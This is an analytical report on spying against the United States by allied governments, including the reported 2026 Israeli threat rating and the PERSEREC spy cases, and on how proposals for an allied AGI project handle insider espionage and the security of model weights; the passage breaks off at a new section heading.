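Foreign governments sometimes refuse an insider's offer of secrets. In April 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, mailed a package of documents on American submarine reactors to a foreign government and offered to sell it thousands more pages. That government gave the package to the FBI in December and helped its agents win Toebbe's trust by letting them display a signal at its embassy in Washington. FBI agents posing as the government's officers then paid him in cryptocurrency for memory cards holding reactor data. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than nineteen years in prison.

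American officials did not name the country, but the New York Times identified it in 2022 as Brazil, which the United States had made a major non-NATO ally in 2019. Brazil was trying to build a nuclear-powered submarine, so it had a strong reason to want the material. Toebbe's case became public because Brazil told the FBI. If Brazil had kept the documents and Toebbe had been a little more careful, the case might never have become public.

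### The threat ratings of June 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran together. After a ceasefire in April, Trump sought a settlement while Netanyahu wanted to resume the bombing. In early June NBC News reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's military intelligence arm, had raised the counterintelligence threat from Israel to "critical", its highest level. RecentlyHeard's *Pentagon Raised Threat Of Israeli Spying On U.S. To Highest Level*, a repost of the NBC report, cites two current American officials and one former one. One of the current officials had seen an internal message announcing the change. One official also described a seven-page document with a chart, which rated Israel's ability to conduct human espionage and technical collection as critical.

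A close partner with excellent intelligence services would rate highly for ability even if it behaved well. But NBC's sources also said that the document listed specific incidents, and that Israel had gone well beyond the spying that allies expect of one another. The New York Times later reported more detail, citing current and former officials who also spoke anonymously. According to the version carried by Business Standard, the previous rating was "high", and several military intelligence offices had contributed to the assessment, along with the agency that oversees contractors' security.

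The allegations come from different reports, and some are more specific than others:

| Alleged incident | When | Who is said to have done it | Source described by the Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting listening devices at the DIA's headquarters | 2021 | Israeli military intelligence officers | DIA report |
| Trying to plant a listening device in a Secret Service vehicle | 2025 | Officers of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service | DIA report |
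| Installing software to tap the phones of American defence personnel in Israel | Before the report was drafted | Not stated | Incidents that preceded the DIA report |
| Eavesdropping on Steve Witkoff, Trump's chief negotiator, and other officials | During the Iran talks | Israeli intelligence | Other recent intelligence reports |

The first two allegations are the most serious, because they describe officers caught in the act. They should also be the easiest to confirm, since a listening device can be photographed and the guards who found it can testify. The allegation about Witkoff is weaker, because the Times reported it as a concern in intelligence reports and did not claim that anyone had shown which calls Israel heard. The Times also named as targets Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and his deputy Michael DiMino, who handles the Middle East. It said it was unclear why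 Israel would single out Colby, though he is a leading advocate of a more restrained foreign policy.

NBC's sources did not know whether a particular incident had triggered the change in rating, while the Times reported that the DIA drafted its assessment after Americans in Israel found the software on their phones. According to the Times, counterintelligence incidents began to increase in late 2024, when the Biden administration was pressing Israel to limit its attacks on Gaza, and continued in 2025, while the Trump administration was considering whether to attack Iran. That timing fits the pattern of the earlier Iran talks, when Israel's security also depended on an American decision that it could influence but not make.

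American officials had also made spying easier. Ynet's *The senior US officials Israel allegedly spied on* (2026) repeats the Times's account of senior members of the administration who flew on private aircraft, discussed national security on their own phones and turned down help from American embassies abroad. Any competent intelligence service could have listened to them, which makes it harder to attribute an interception to a particular one.

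### Denials and doubts

The Israeli embassy in Washington called the claim that Israel spies on the United States "completely false". Its spokesperson said Israel collected intelligence on its enemies, not its allies, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was misinformed or politically motivated. A White House official, also anonymous, said the entire story was false and came from somebody with no knowledge of what was going on, although NBC had cited three sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

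Israel's denial is general, like those it issued over the Franklin affair and the earlier Iran talks. Israel has not always been candid about spying on the United States, and acknowledged Pollard as its agent only in 1998. The White House's denial carries less weight because the administration was trying to preserve a wartime alliance. Neither the two governments nor the officials who made the accusation published anything that would let an outsider check it.

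In Israel, the sharpest criticism came from Barda (2026), in *The espionage affair*, an opinion article published the day after the news broke. He argued that Israel had carefully avoided spying on American soil since Pollard, and that the document reportedly contained only "concerns", with no forensic evidence of a breach. He also thought that officials opposed to the alliance had leaked the assessment to defeat Section 224 of the annual defence bill, which Congress was then considering. The provision would expand American and Israeli cooperation on military technology, including artificial intelligence, and require the Pentagon to appoint a senior official to coordinate it.

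He is right that the public has seen no evidence. But according to the Times, the document described two attempts to plant listening devices, which are findings rather than concerns. The timing of the leak suggests a political purpose, but Congress nearly always has legislation on Israel before it, and a politically motivated leak can still be accurate.

Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German intelligence expert whom DW interviewed, also suspected a political motive. He was convinced that the American government had approved the leak because Trump wanted to put pressure on Israel without cutting its military aid before the November elections. His theory requires the White House to have secretly approved a story it publicly called false, whereas Barda's requires disloyal officials. Neither man offered evidence beyond the motive. Schmidt-Eenboom also thought it irrelevant whether the information was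 true, although he believed that the two countries regularly spied on each other.

Israel may have learned some of what it knew about the talks without spying. Edelson (2026), in *US raises Israeli espionage threat level, citing concerns over intelligence gathering*, notes that two weeks earlier Israeli security officials had told the Times that Washington was excluding them almost completely and that they were learning about US contacts with Tehran through regional leaders and diplomats. This explanation resembles Israel's defence in 2015. Getting information this way is lawful and ordinary, but it could not explain a listening device in a Secret Service car.

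American counterintelligence has pursued false leads about Israel before. In June 2026 the FBI began releasing an early investigative file, classified "Espionage, Israel", to IRmep, which had requested it twelve years earlier. Ynet's *FBI's secret 'Israel file'* describes agents in 1950 checking the hotel bill, flight and telephone calls of an Israeli consul who had come to San Francisco to give a public lecture. The file also contains potentially much more serious suspicions about leaked government documents, but many of its inquiries came to nothing.

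### South Korea's rating and the building in Kiryat Gat

The officials who spoke to the Times said Israel's rating in June 2026 was higher than those of all other allies and some adversaries. Only South Korea came close, with a rating of "high" in certain situations. The officials did not specify the situations, describe any incident or say when South Korea had received the rating, so there is much less evidence for the claim about South Korea than for the claims about Israel. The South Korea claim is consistent with the Energy Department's listing and the charges against Terry, but agencies that share their suspicions may be repeating one another.

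The higher rating did not stop cooperation. The American and Israeli militaries had never coordinated more closely, and Israeli officers were working beside Americans at Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. The United States was giving Israel huge amounts of tactical information, and NBC's sources saw no effect on the daily exchange of intelligence. They expected the main practical effect to be that American officials would take more care when visiting Israel or meeting Israelis. The Times reported that the Pentagon might restrict what it shared with Israeli officers, which would complicate joint planning.

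The Israelis already had the tactical information. According to the officials, they were spying on American strategy, which Washington was not sharing. They wanted to know whether Trump would resume the war or make a deal.

The two countries also share a building in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, where the American-led Civil-Military Coordination Center supervises the Gaza ceasefire and humanitarian aid. Israelis and Americans work side by side there, but each country has its own floor for its most sensitive conversations. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Israeli personnel had been recording meetings in the building, openly and covertly, and that the American commander had told his Israeli counterpart that the recording had to stop. The Israeli military said that it documented meetings it attended, in an agreed and transparent way, and that it was absurd to claim it was gathering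 intelligence on its partners.

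## What the recorded cases show when they are counted

Nobody has stood trial over the recordings in Kiryat Gat or the alleged bugging of American officials. Americans who hand secrets to foreign governments are better documented, because most of them end up in court. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences. It draws on a database that the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) had been building for about thirty years.

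### How the researchers gathered the cases

The Pentagon founded PERSEREC in 1986, the year after the FBI uncovered the Walker spy ring in the Navy. Its researchers collect press reports, biographies and other published accounts of each spy, and have used classified investigative files to fill some gaps. They follow a codebook to record each person's background, job, clearance, motives, methods and punishment.

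The database includes people convicted of espionage, as well as people who defected, died before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, provided the evidence of espionage was clear. It therefore includes Michael Schwartz, whom the Navy discharged without a trial for giving documents to the Saudis. But it covers only American citizens.

Some of the coding is debatable. Herbig lists Jonathan Pollard as a recruit, although he offered his services at his first meeting with an Israeli officer. In an older study, *Cold War Spies*, which lists 139 Americans charged with spying, Taylor and Snow (1997) wrote a month before Robert Kim's guilty plea that he appeared to have been a mole, meaning an agent whom one government sends to penetrate another. But the FBI's evidence suggests that he offered to help South Korea after living in the United States for almost thirty years.

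### How many served friendly governments

Herbig gives no total for friendly governments, but her appendix names the country to which each person gave, or tried to give, information. By this report's count, that country was a treaty ally or close security partner at the time for 22 of the 209 people, about 11 percent.

| Began spying | Americans in the database | Friendly recipient | Share | Countries |
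|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 3 | 4% | Greece, Israel, Netherlands |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 5 | 7% | Israel (2), Philippines (2), Taiwan |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 14 | 21% | Israel (3), Philippines (3), France (2), Ecuador, Egypt, El Salvador, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan |

The total of 22 depends on which cases one counts. Three of them, John Charlton, Roy Oakley and Stewart Nozette, tried to sell secrets to undercover FBI agents, so their cases are evidence that some Americans would sell secrets to France or Israel, but not that either government would buy them. Another, the engineer Noshir Gowadia, dealt with China as well as Israel and several European countries, and court documents do not always make clear whether his contacts were officials or businessmen.

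The count of 22 leaves out Samuel Loring Morison, who passed satellite photographs to a British magazine, and Ronald Hoffman, who passed rocket software to Japanese companies. It also leaves out four people who dealt with South Africa, Jordan or Liberia, countries whose ties to Washington were weaker or strained at the time. Removing the three FBI stings lowers the total to 19, and adding the six doubtful cases to the original 22 raises it to 28.

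On any of these counts, friendly governments' share was highest after 1990, mainly because spying for Moscow collapsed. Before 1980, an American on the list began spying for a friendly government about once a decade. Five began in the 1980s, and about five a decade did from 1990 onwards. Instances involving the Soviet Union, Russia or Eastern Europe fell from 53 among people who started in the 1980s to ten among those who started later.

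PERSEREC also broadened its definition of espionage in its later reports, adding leaks to the press, work as an unregistered foreign agent, export violations and economic espionage. But the broader list still omits Elliot Doxer, who pleaded guilty to economic espionage in 2011 after offering an internet company's secrets to the Israeli consulate in Boston.

None of the 22 recorded cases began after 2009. This is weak reassurance, because such spying can take a long time to discover. The FBI arrested Steven Lalas 16 years after he started working for Greece, and Ben-Ami Kadish 29 years after he started working for Israel.

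Dictus used a different PERSEREC list, which covers 180 people from 1975 to 2008 and includes some foreigners. The Soviet Union or Russia was the recipient in at least 73 cases and China in 18. Israel and the Philippines, with five each, were again the most frequent friendly recipients. But he counted recipients rather than people, so one seller could appear several times. Hoffman, for example, also approached companies in Germany, Italy, Israel and South Africa.

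### What intelligence services report about friends

Dictus also asked whether friendship changes what intelligence services report. Some international relations theorists argue that alliances are temporary and that a state should watch its allies as it watches its enemies. If they are right, reports on the two should look alike. Others argue that friendship changes how states behave, in which case the reports should differ.

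He tested this on the American side, using the President's Daily Brief from 1961 to 1973. He transcribed the briefs and identified the countries each item concerned, which gave 48,099 observations. He then placed every country on a four-point scale (communist states, neutral countries, non-NATO allies, NATO members) and used software to count the positive and negative words in each item.

Items about friendlier countries contained slightly more positive words and slightly more negative words. In the main model, the average item about a NATO member contained about 4.2 positive and 5.3 negative words, compared with 4.0 and 4.9 for an item about a communist state. With so many observations, even differences this small are statistically significant. Tests with four other word lists, which measured the words as a share of each item, found differences in the same direction. The tone of a report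 is weak evidence of how much spying lay behind it.

Dictus used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to find that reporting on allies focuses more on economic, commercial and political matters. One group for NATO countries concerned the dispute over Cyprus. He drew the contrast by reading these groups and did not test it statistically. The Vietnam War may also account for part of the difference. Vietnam appeared more often than any other country, and neighbouring Laos and Cambodia counted as neutral, which would have made reporting outside the alliances look more military.

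Dictus turned to the PERSEREC cases to show that allies make similar choices when they spy on the United States, but he gave examples rather than classifying and counting the secrets in them. One of his main examples, the CIA's operation in Paris in the 1990s, was American spying on an ally. There is therefore reasonable evidence that Washington's reporting on its friends had a different emphasis, but much weaker evidence that its friends choose American secrets in the same way.

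### The insiders compared

The people in this table passed information to a friendly government or to people connected with one, or were suspected of doing so. The table excludes Klaus Fuchs, Alan Nunn May and Gregg Bergersen because their material went to the Soviet Union or China.

| Insider and recipient | Citizenship | Employer | How it began | Payment | Type of secret | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
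| Steven Lalas, Greece | US | Army, then State Department | Disputed | About $24,000 for his last two years | Diplomatic and military reports, names of CIA officers | 14 years |
| Ben-Ami Kadish, Israel | US | Army weapons centre | Recruited | None known | Weapons designs and data | $50,000 fine |
| Jonathan Pollard, Israel | US | Navy | Volunteered through an intermediary | Up to $2,500 a month, cash and gifts | Intelligence on the Middle East and Soviet arms | Life, paroled after 30 years |
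| Marc Goldberg, France (officials denied a role) | French | Software company | Came under a French government programme | Paid by France, according to one account | Source code | 1,000 hours of community service |
| Phillip Seldon, El Salvador | US | Army | Shared with a colleague | None known | Military documents | 2 years |
| Michael Schwartz, Saudi Arabia | US | Navy | Shared with colleagues | None | Military documents | Discharge without trial |
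| Donald Keyser, Taiwan (denied) | US | State Department | Relationship with an intelligence officer | None known | Classified papers at home; none proven to have reached Taiwan | 1 year and 1 day |
| Robert Kim, South Korea | US, naturalised | Navy | Volunteered, by the FBI's evidence | None; asked for help finding a job | Reports on Asia, ship-tracking system | 9 years |
| Leandro Aragoncillo, Philippine politicians | US, naturalised | Marines at the White House, then FBI | Recruited | None known | Reports on Philippine politics | 10 years |
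| Lawrence Franklin, lobbyists and an Israeli diplomat | US | Defense Department | Volunteered | None; hoped for a White House job | Policy on Iran | Over 12 years, cut to 10 months outside prison |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Saudi Arabia | US and Lebanese | Twitter | Recruited | At least $200,000 and a watch | Users' private data | 3½ years; new sentencing ordered |
| Ali Alzabarah, Saudi Arabia (alleged) | Saudi | Twitter | Recruited, according to the FBI | Not established | Users' private data | Fled; no trial |

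Half of these people met their foreign contacts through legitimate work. Kim was translating at an intelligence exchange, Schwartz and Seldon were advising foreign forces, and Keyser, Franklin and Abouammo dealt with foreigners as part of their jobs. But Pollard reached the Israelis through someone who knew his family, and Aragoncillo's contacts came from Philippine politics.

Attachment to the other country was a common motive, but birthplace did not reliably predict it. Kim and Aragoncillo were immigrants, and Pollard and Kadish were born in the United States. In Herbig's database, 30 of the 67 people who began spying after 1990 acted at least partly out of divided loyalties, meaning that they put another country or cause before the United States. Thirteen of the 30 were American by birth. Schwartz and Seldon seem instead to have wanted to help people they worked with, and Franklin mainly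 wanted to change American policy.

Few of the insiders made much money. Only Lalas, Pollard and Abouammo are known to have been paid by the governments they served, though Goldberg may have been too. Kadish took no money while he was spying, but Herbig mentions hints that somebody quietly supported him in retirement. Unpaid spying is also common beyond the cases involving allies. Herbig found that 68 percent of spies who began after 1990 received nothing, often because the authorities caught them before anyone could pay them.

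Most of the government insiders supplied information about the recipient's own region or American policy towards it. Kadish, who supplied weapons data, is the clearest exception. Only Goldberg took commercial secrets, which does not fit the economic emphasis Dictus describes. But the table will understate commercial spying because it is drawn mostly from American prosecutions. The French employees who gave away IBM's and Texas Instruments' secrets worked in Europe, and their companies simply fired them.

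The punishments follow no clear pattern. Pollard received a life sentence, while no other sentence in these cases exceeded 14 years. Kadish, who worked for the same Israeli handler, did not go to prison.

There is also no clear difference in how the spying began. Of the 22 people with friendly recipients, Herbig classifies nine as volunteers and eleven as recruits, and leaves two unclassified. In the database as a whole, volunteers outnumber recruits 120 to 87. The gap may mean nothing, because there are so few friendly cases and Pollard's classification is open to question.

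### What the counts cannot show

The database's most serious gap for an allied AGI project is that it leaves out foreigners. Herbig mentions Yu Xin Kang, the Chinese courier who helped deceive Bergersen, but does not count her because she was not an American. The Israeli officers who carried boxes of documents out of Recon Optical would not qualify either. An allied project would admit many people like those officers, who would be in the building lawfully but owe their loyalty to another government. The 209 cases can help predict how the project's American staff might behave, but they contain almost no information about its allied staff.

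Counts that do include foreigners often record where the spies came from but not which government they worked for. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson 2017) reports that 85 percent of the economic espionage cases that led to criminal charges after 1996 involved spies from Asian countries, including China, Taiwan, South Korea and India. China was the most active of these, but the figure does not show how many of the other spies worked for a friendly government.

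Lists of known spies also leave out the spies whom investigators missed, and investigators do not look equally hard everywhere. The FBI has long watched the embassies of countries such as the Soviet Union, and Herbig notes that volunteers kept walking into them anyway. American counterintelligence paid less attention to Israel before Pollard's arrest. If a volunteer was more likely to be seen entering a hostile embassy than a friendly one, the 11 percent is probably too low. But a friendly government can also raise the figure by reporting a volunteer, as Brazil apparently did with Jonathan Toebbe.

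Diplomatic concerns can keep a case out of court. Major and Oleson describe how, shortly before Pearl Harbor, the FBI arrested Japanese intelligence officers on the West Coast. Tokyo threatened to arrest American officers in Japan, the State Department asked the prosecutor not to proceed, and the Japanese officers went home. Japan was a rival at the time, and Washington has stronger reasons to avoid embarrassing a friend. Such considerations may have helped Schwartz, though Pollard's case shows that friendship does not guarantee leniency. Prosecutors also accept lesser pleas to protect secrets or because their evidence is weak, whichever country is involved, so a light sentence is not in itself evidence of diplomatic pressure.

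Interception rarely leads to a prosecution. If Israel listened to American negotiators, or Germany's BND collected calls from the White House, neither needed an American insider, so there was no one to record in a database of American spies. Major and Oleson quote a 2007 speech in which the head of American counterintelligence said that 140 foreign intelligence services were trying to penetrate the United States, while Dictus's list of recipients contains 29 countries. Many of the other services may have failed, relied on interception or escaped notice.

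Even a complete list of cases would not show how likely an allied employee is to spy. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. For their 139 known spies, that would require almost 14 million people with access. The estimate also assumes that no spy escaped detection, and it covers Americans spying for anyone, mostly the Soviet Union.

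To calculate a rate for allied nationals, one would need to know how many have had access to American secrets (*N*), how many investigators have caught (*D*) and what fraction of spies investigators catch (*p*). The proportion who spied would then be roughly:

*D* ÷ (*p* × *N*)

Suppose investigators caught ten spies among 10,000 allied nationals. If they catch half of all spies, about 0.2 percent of the group spied. If they catch one in ten, the figure is 1 percent. If the group numbered 100,000, both figures would be a tenth as large.

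The American government does not publish *N*, and nobody knows *p*. The closest thing to a published denominator is the American embassy's count of more than 2,000 South Korean visitors to Energy Department laboratories, which covers only one country and one year.

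## Proposals to build AGI with allies, and how they treat spying

How many allied nationals would see American secrets in an AGI project depends on its design, and so far the designs are only proposals. As of October 2026, private companies build the most capable AI models, and no government appears to have announced an AGI project with allied members. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post from May 2026, compared events with the forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. It found that the leading companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars for one, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so those forecasts could still come true.

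Two proposals would give allies a place in an American-led project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. Forethought's research note *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The note uses Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, as a model.

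Forethought, a research organisation, published the note as unfinished work. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the note and related papers, says Forethought's researchers do not currently plan to take most of this work further. The note's author has also become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, for two reasons unrelated to spying. The author now thinks it more likely that a software-driven surge in AI progress would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the problem of making AI do what its developers intend.

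### Why invite allies?

Belfield first argues that allies could share the cost of building AGI. If past trends continue, he expects a single leading training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster about ten times as much. Allies also control things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity.

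He also argues that a joint project would be less reckless than a national one. Several governments and companies would have to discuss the evidence before taking a dangerous step, and an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington would find it hard to secretly persuade all its partners to support one.

Allies left out could withhold their resources and start a project of their own. Belfield calls this a second-best choice for them and doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American protection. The Forethought note lists harsher threats. Excluded countries could refuse to sell chip-making equipment, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or build capable models of their own and threaten to sell the weights to China. Some might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The note concedes that many of these threats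 seem far-fetched today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. It considers hostile acts by friendly governments outside the project, but not by those inside it.

### Who would decide

Belfield would invite Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and some members of the European Union and NATO, such as France and the Netherlands. He expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, who could object or leave. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined at one of three levels. A country's level reflected how much it paid, and affected how much technology it received and how soon it got the aircraft.

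Forethought's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence in the alliance known as Five Eyes, and the author chose the other four because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan could invest but would not be a founder. Shares in the project would determine votes:

| Holder | Share |
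|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies (companies could not vote) | 23% |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which would need two-thirds of the votes, include choosing the company that develops the AI, deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights, and setting limits on the AI's instructions, for example to stop it being loyal to any single country. The United States could block a major decision but could not pass one alone. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would hold 67 percent, just over two-thirds. The note's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty does not include this condition.

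Belfield's design would give partners a little less reason to spy on Washington's plans, because he expects a joint project to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and what data and computing power it will use. But partners would not learn from this how the president meant to use the finished system.

### Where the weights would be

Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, with American national security agencies running their physical, computer and personnel security. Users in the member countries could reach the finished model over the internet while the weights stayed in America. But he adds that members might want the weights themselves, in which case the project could send them to licensed companies or agencies in each country, much as an enrichment plant sends uranium fuel to power stations. Inspectors would watch the licence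 holders to prevent them from copying the model or retraining it to do dangerous things. These inspections are the closest he comes to guarding against a partner, and they would begin only after the weights had left American control.

The Forethought plan puts half the computing power in the United States and half on the territory of other founders. Leaders of all the founding countries could use a switch to shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, and the author suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. It divides a secret number *s* so that any *k* of the holders can recover it together, while fewer than *k* learn nothing. Whoever divides the secret chooses random numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and writes the formula

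*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

The first holder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. If *k* is 2, the formula describes a straight line. For example, if *s* is 7 and *a*₁ is 3, the first holder gets 10 and the second gets 13. Many lines pass through the first point, but only one passes through both, and its value at *x* = 0 is 7. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. In practice the secret would probably be the key that decrypts the weights, because the weights are an enormous file.

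The proposal does not specify *k*. If *k* were nine, any one founder could prevent the others from using the model. If it were five, five founders could recover the weights without the United States.

Splitting the key protects a stored copy, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Half of the computers would be abroad, where a host country's intelligence service could try to copy the weights. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it. Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, recommends this protection but warns that attackers regularly get around it. Splitting the key would also not protect the training methods that engineers know. The draft treaty would give the project ownership of those methods, but it does not settle whether member governments could see them.

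### Adversaries first

Belfield accepts that bringing in allies would reduce security somewhat. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

Belfield's security discussion is about theft and sabotage by adversaries. He writes that Washington might worry that admitting allies would make it easier for adversaries to get in, and in a footnote he connects this worry to Klaus Fuchs. But he does not consider that a partner's own intelligence service might take what the agreement withheld from it, as Israeli officers did while their government was paying Recon Optical for a camera.

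He argues that the risk is manageable because the United States already shares sensitive secrets with NATO, with Britain and Australia under the AUKUS defence pact, and with the other Five Eyes countries. This argument is reasonable for Britain, Canada and Australia, but weaker for France, which was in NATO when its officers were recruiting spies inside IBM. It does not cover Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which belong to none of these groups.

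He also notes that many US government facilities admit only citizens, sometimes only native-born ones, with no close friends or relatives in adversary states. If the project applied the citizenship rule, it could not employ the British and Canadian researchers whose talent he counts among the benefits of the partnership. If it dropped the rule, it would need another way to handle employees who owe loyalty to another government. Checking for relatives in adversary states would not help, because a South Korean engineer's family would be in South Korea, an ally.

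The Forethought draft defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", which could include attacks by members. Elsewhere it focuses mainly on the threat from outsiders. Countries that stay out would receive a share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to give them less reason to steal the weights. To qualify, they must not have launched cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. The draft contains no similar condition for members, who promise to seek permission for large training runs, accept oversight of their own AI training, and abide by the project's other agreements. Those agreements could include a ban on spying, but the draft does not include one.

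Two American texts that put security first are even more concerned with China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymous. It concludes that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. A footnote adds that the laboratories "are likely penetrated by other powers as well", without naming any. Harris and Harris say they single out China because it is an aggressive adversary with the researchers, electricity and chips to be a real competitor. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the evidence for both claims of penetration is hard to judge because it consists largely of unnamed officials' opinions, and parts of the report are blacked out.

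Harris and Harris want the project built, secured and controlled in America, but would also hire foreigners. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad. They would therefore greatly expand Limited Access Authorization, a programme that helps American national laboratories hire foreign experts. They would also replace the ordinary clearance process, which they consider slow and poorly informed, with one that checks foreign-language sources, family locations and travel histories.

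These checks would suit the threat described, in which Chinese officials put pressure on researchers through relatives or property in China. Friendly intelligence services have mostly relied on sympathy, money or professional contact.

The Gladstone report also recommends closer work with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments to protect the chip industry from spies and saboteurs. American counterintelligence officers would then rely on colleagues in countries whose governments or companies have taken American secrets. That is normal between allies, but the report has no advice on handling it.

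In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threats and does not discuss spying by allies. Yet he predicts that AI will become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world", which would include allied agencies. He also lists London among the places where laboratories leak their secrets, so some of the secrets he wants to protect are already in an allied country.

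He thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands have access to the most important secrets. He would vet and monitor those few closely, keep them apart from other teams, and limit their freedom to leave. Limits on leaving would be particularly hard to impose on an engineer lent by an allied government for two years.

In *the free world must prevail*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner writes of working with allies to preserve a "healthy lead of democratic allies" under American leadership. According to *AGI as National Security*, an anonymous online summary, he modelled this coalition on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which brought Fuchs to Los Alamos.

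### A partnership without the United States

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose developing advanced AI without the United States. Their proposal is for "AI bridge powers", countries with talent, data and computing power but not enough to compete alone. They argue that these countries now have to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

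In this plan, the United States is one of the governments that might spy. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country with leading AI companies could copy the sensitive data that foreigners send to its models and use it for political or economic advantage. They also fear that foreign owners of data centres could tamper with a model or cut off access. They give no example of the US government copying data this way, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked make their concern about it understandable. Their partnership would still need American chips, so it could hardly avoid depending on the United States.

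Members would build a few shared facilities, fewer than one per country, and would agree on how to share the industrial secrets they developed together. The blueprint allows different levels of participation, partly because of national security risks, but does not discuss members spying on one another. It also does not name the members, so they cannot be compared with the record of friendly governments spying on the United States.

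The plan could move American secrets abroad without any spying. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the partnership hopes to "call home" many of them. The figure includes people who now work for American companies and may not want to leave. Any who left would take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them, as the French scientists did when they left Montreal.

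### The proposed members and their records

Belfield and Forethought both name proposed members, but neither compares its list with the history of spying on the United States, so the table does. A country with no entry in Herbig's database may still have intercepted American communications. The lettered countries are from the GAO's 1996 testimony, and the identities given for them come from an unofficial note of rumours.

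| Country | Belfield | Forethought | Record of spying on the United States | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Named | Founder | No known American insider served it; Fuchs and Nunn May spied for the Soviet Union | Convictions of the two scientists |
| Canada, Australia | Named | Founders | No American insider | Herbig's database |
| New Zealand | Not named | Founder | No American insider | Herbig's database |
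| Netherlands | Named | Founder | One American insider, who began before 1980 | Herbig's database |
| Germany | Not named, but in the EU and NATO | Founder | Recorded calls by Hillary Clinton and John Kerry; searched for White House numbers | Press reports; German officials called the recordings accidental. Rumoured to be Country C |
| France | Named | Could join later | Recruited employees of American companies; listed American firms as targets | Press reports, American officials, and a former DGSE chief's admission of economic collection. Rumoured to be Country B |
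| Japan | Named | Founder | Hitachi bought stolen IBM secrets; a scientist allegedly stole for a state-funded institute | Guilty pleas by Hitachi employees, with the government's role disputed; an indictment that never reached trial. Rumoured to be Country D |
| South Korea | Named | Founder | Received Robert Kim's documents; allegedly used Sue Mi Terry | Kim's guilty plea; an indictment that Terry denies; anonymous officials' account of a "high" threat rating |
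| Taiwan | Named | Could invest, not a founder | Its intelligence officer had a secret relationship with Donald Keyser | Keyser's guilty plea to lesser offences; no proof that secrets reached Taiwan, which denied spying |

South Korea is on both lists and has the clearest proven case. The case against France is broader, but no American court has convicted a French officer.

The English-speaking countries have the cleanest records on spying against the United States, and both proposals treat them as trusted intelligence partners. The countries invited mainly for their chip industries have worse records. This does not disqualify Japan or South Korea, but security officers would have to plan for partners chosen for reasons other than trust.

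Neither list includes Israel, the country with the "critical" threat rating reported in June 2026. Israel could still apply to join the Forethought project, whose draft treaty invites every other country, including China, to become a later member. Excluding a country that was willing to invest and obey the rules would require two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could not keep Israel or China out by itself. Belfield, however, thinks that admitting an adversary would pose an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft.

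## What the cases imply for trusting allied insiders with AGI secrets

Anyone negotiating an allied AGI project would have to decide which foreign officials and engineers may see which secrets. The record of spying by friendly governments is the best evidence available for that decision, but it is limited. It covers only spies who were caught or accused, and most of them took papers about armies, diplomacy or trade. People can draw several lessons from it, some of which conflict.

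### Does sharing remove the reason to steal?

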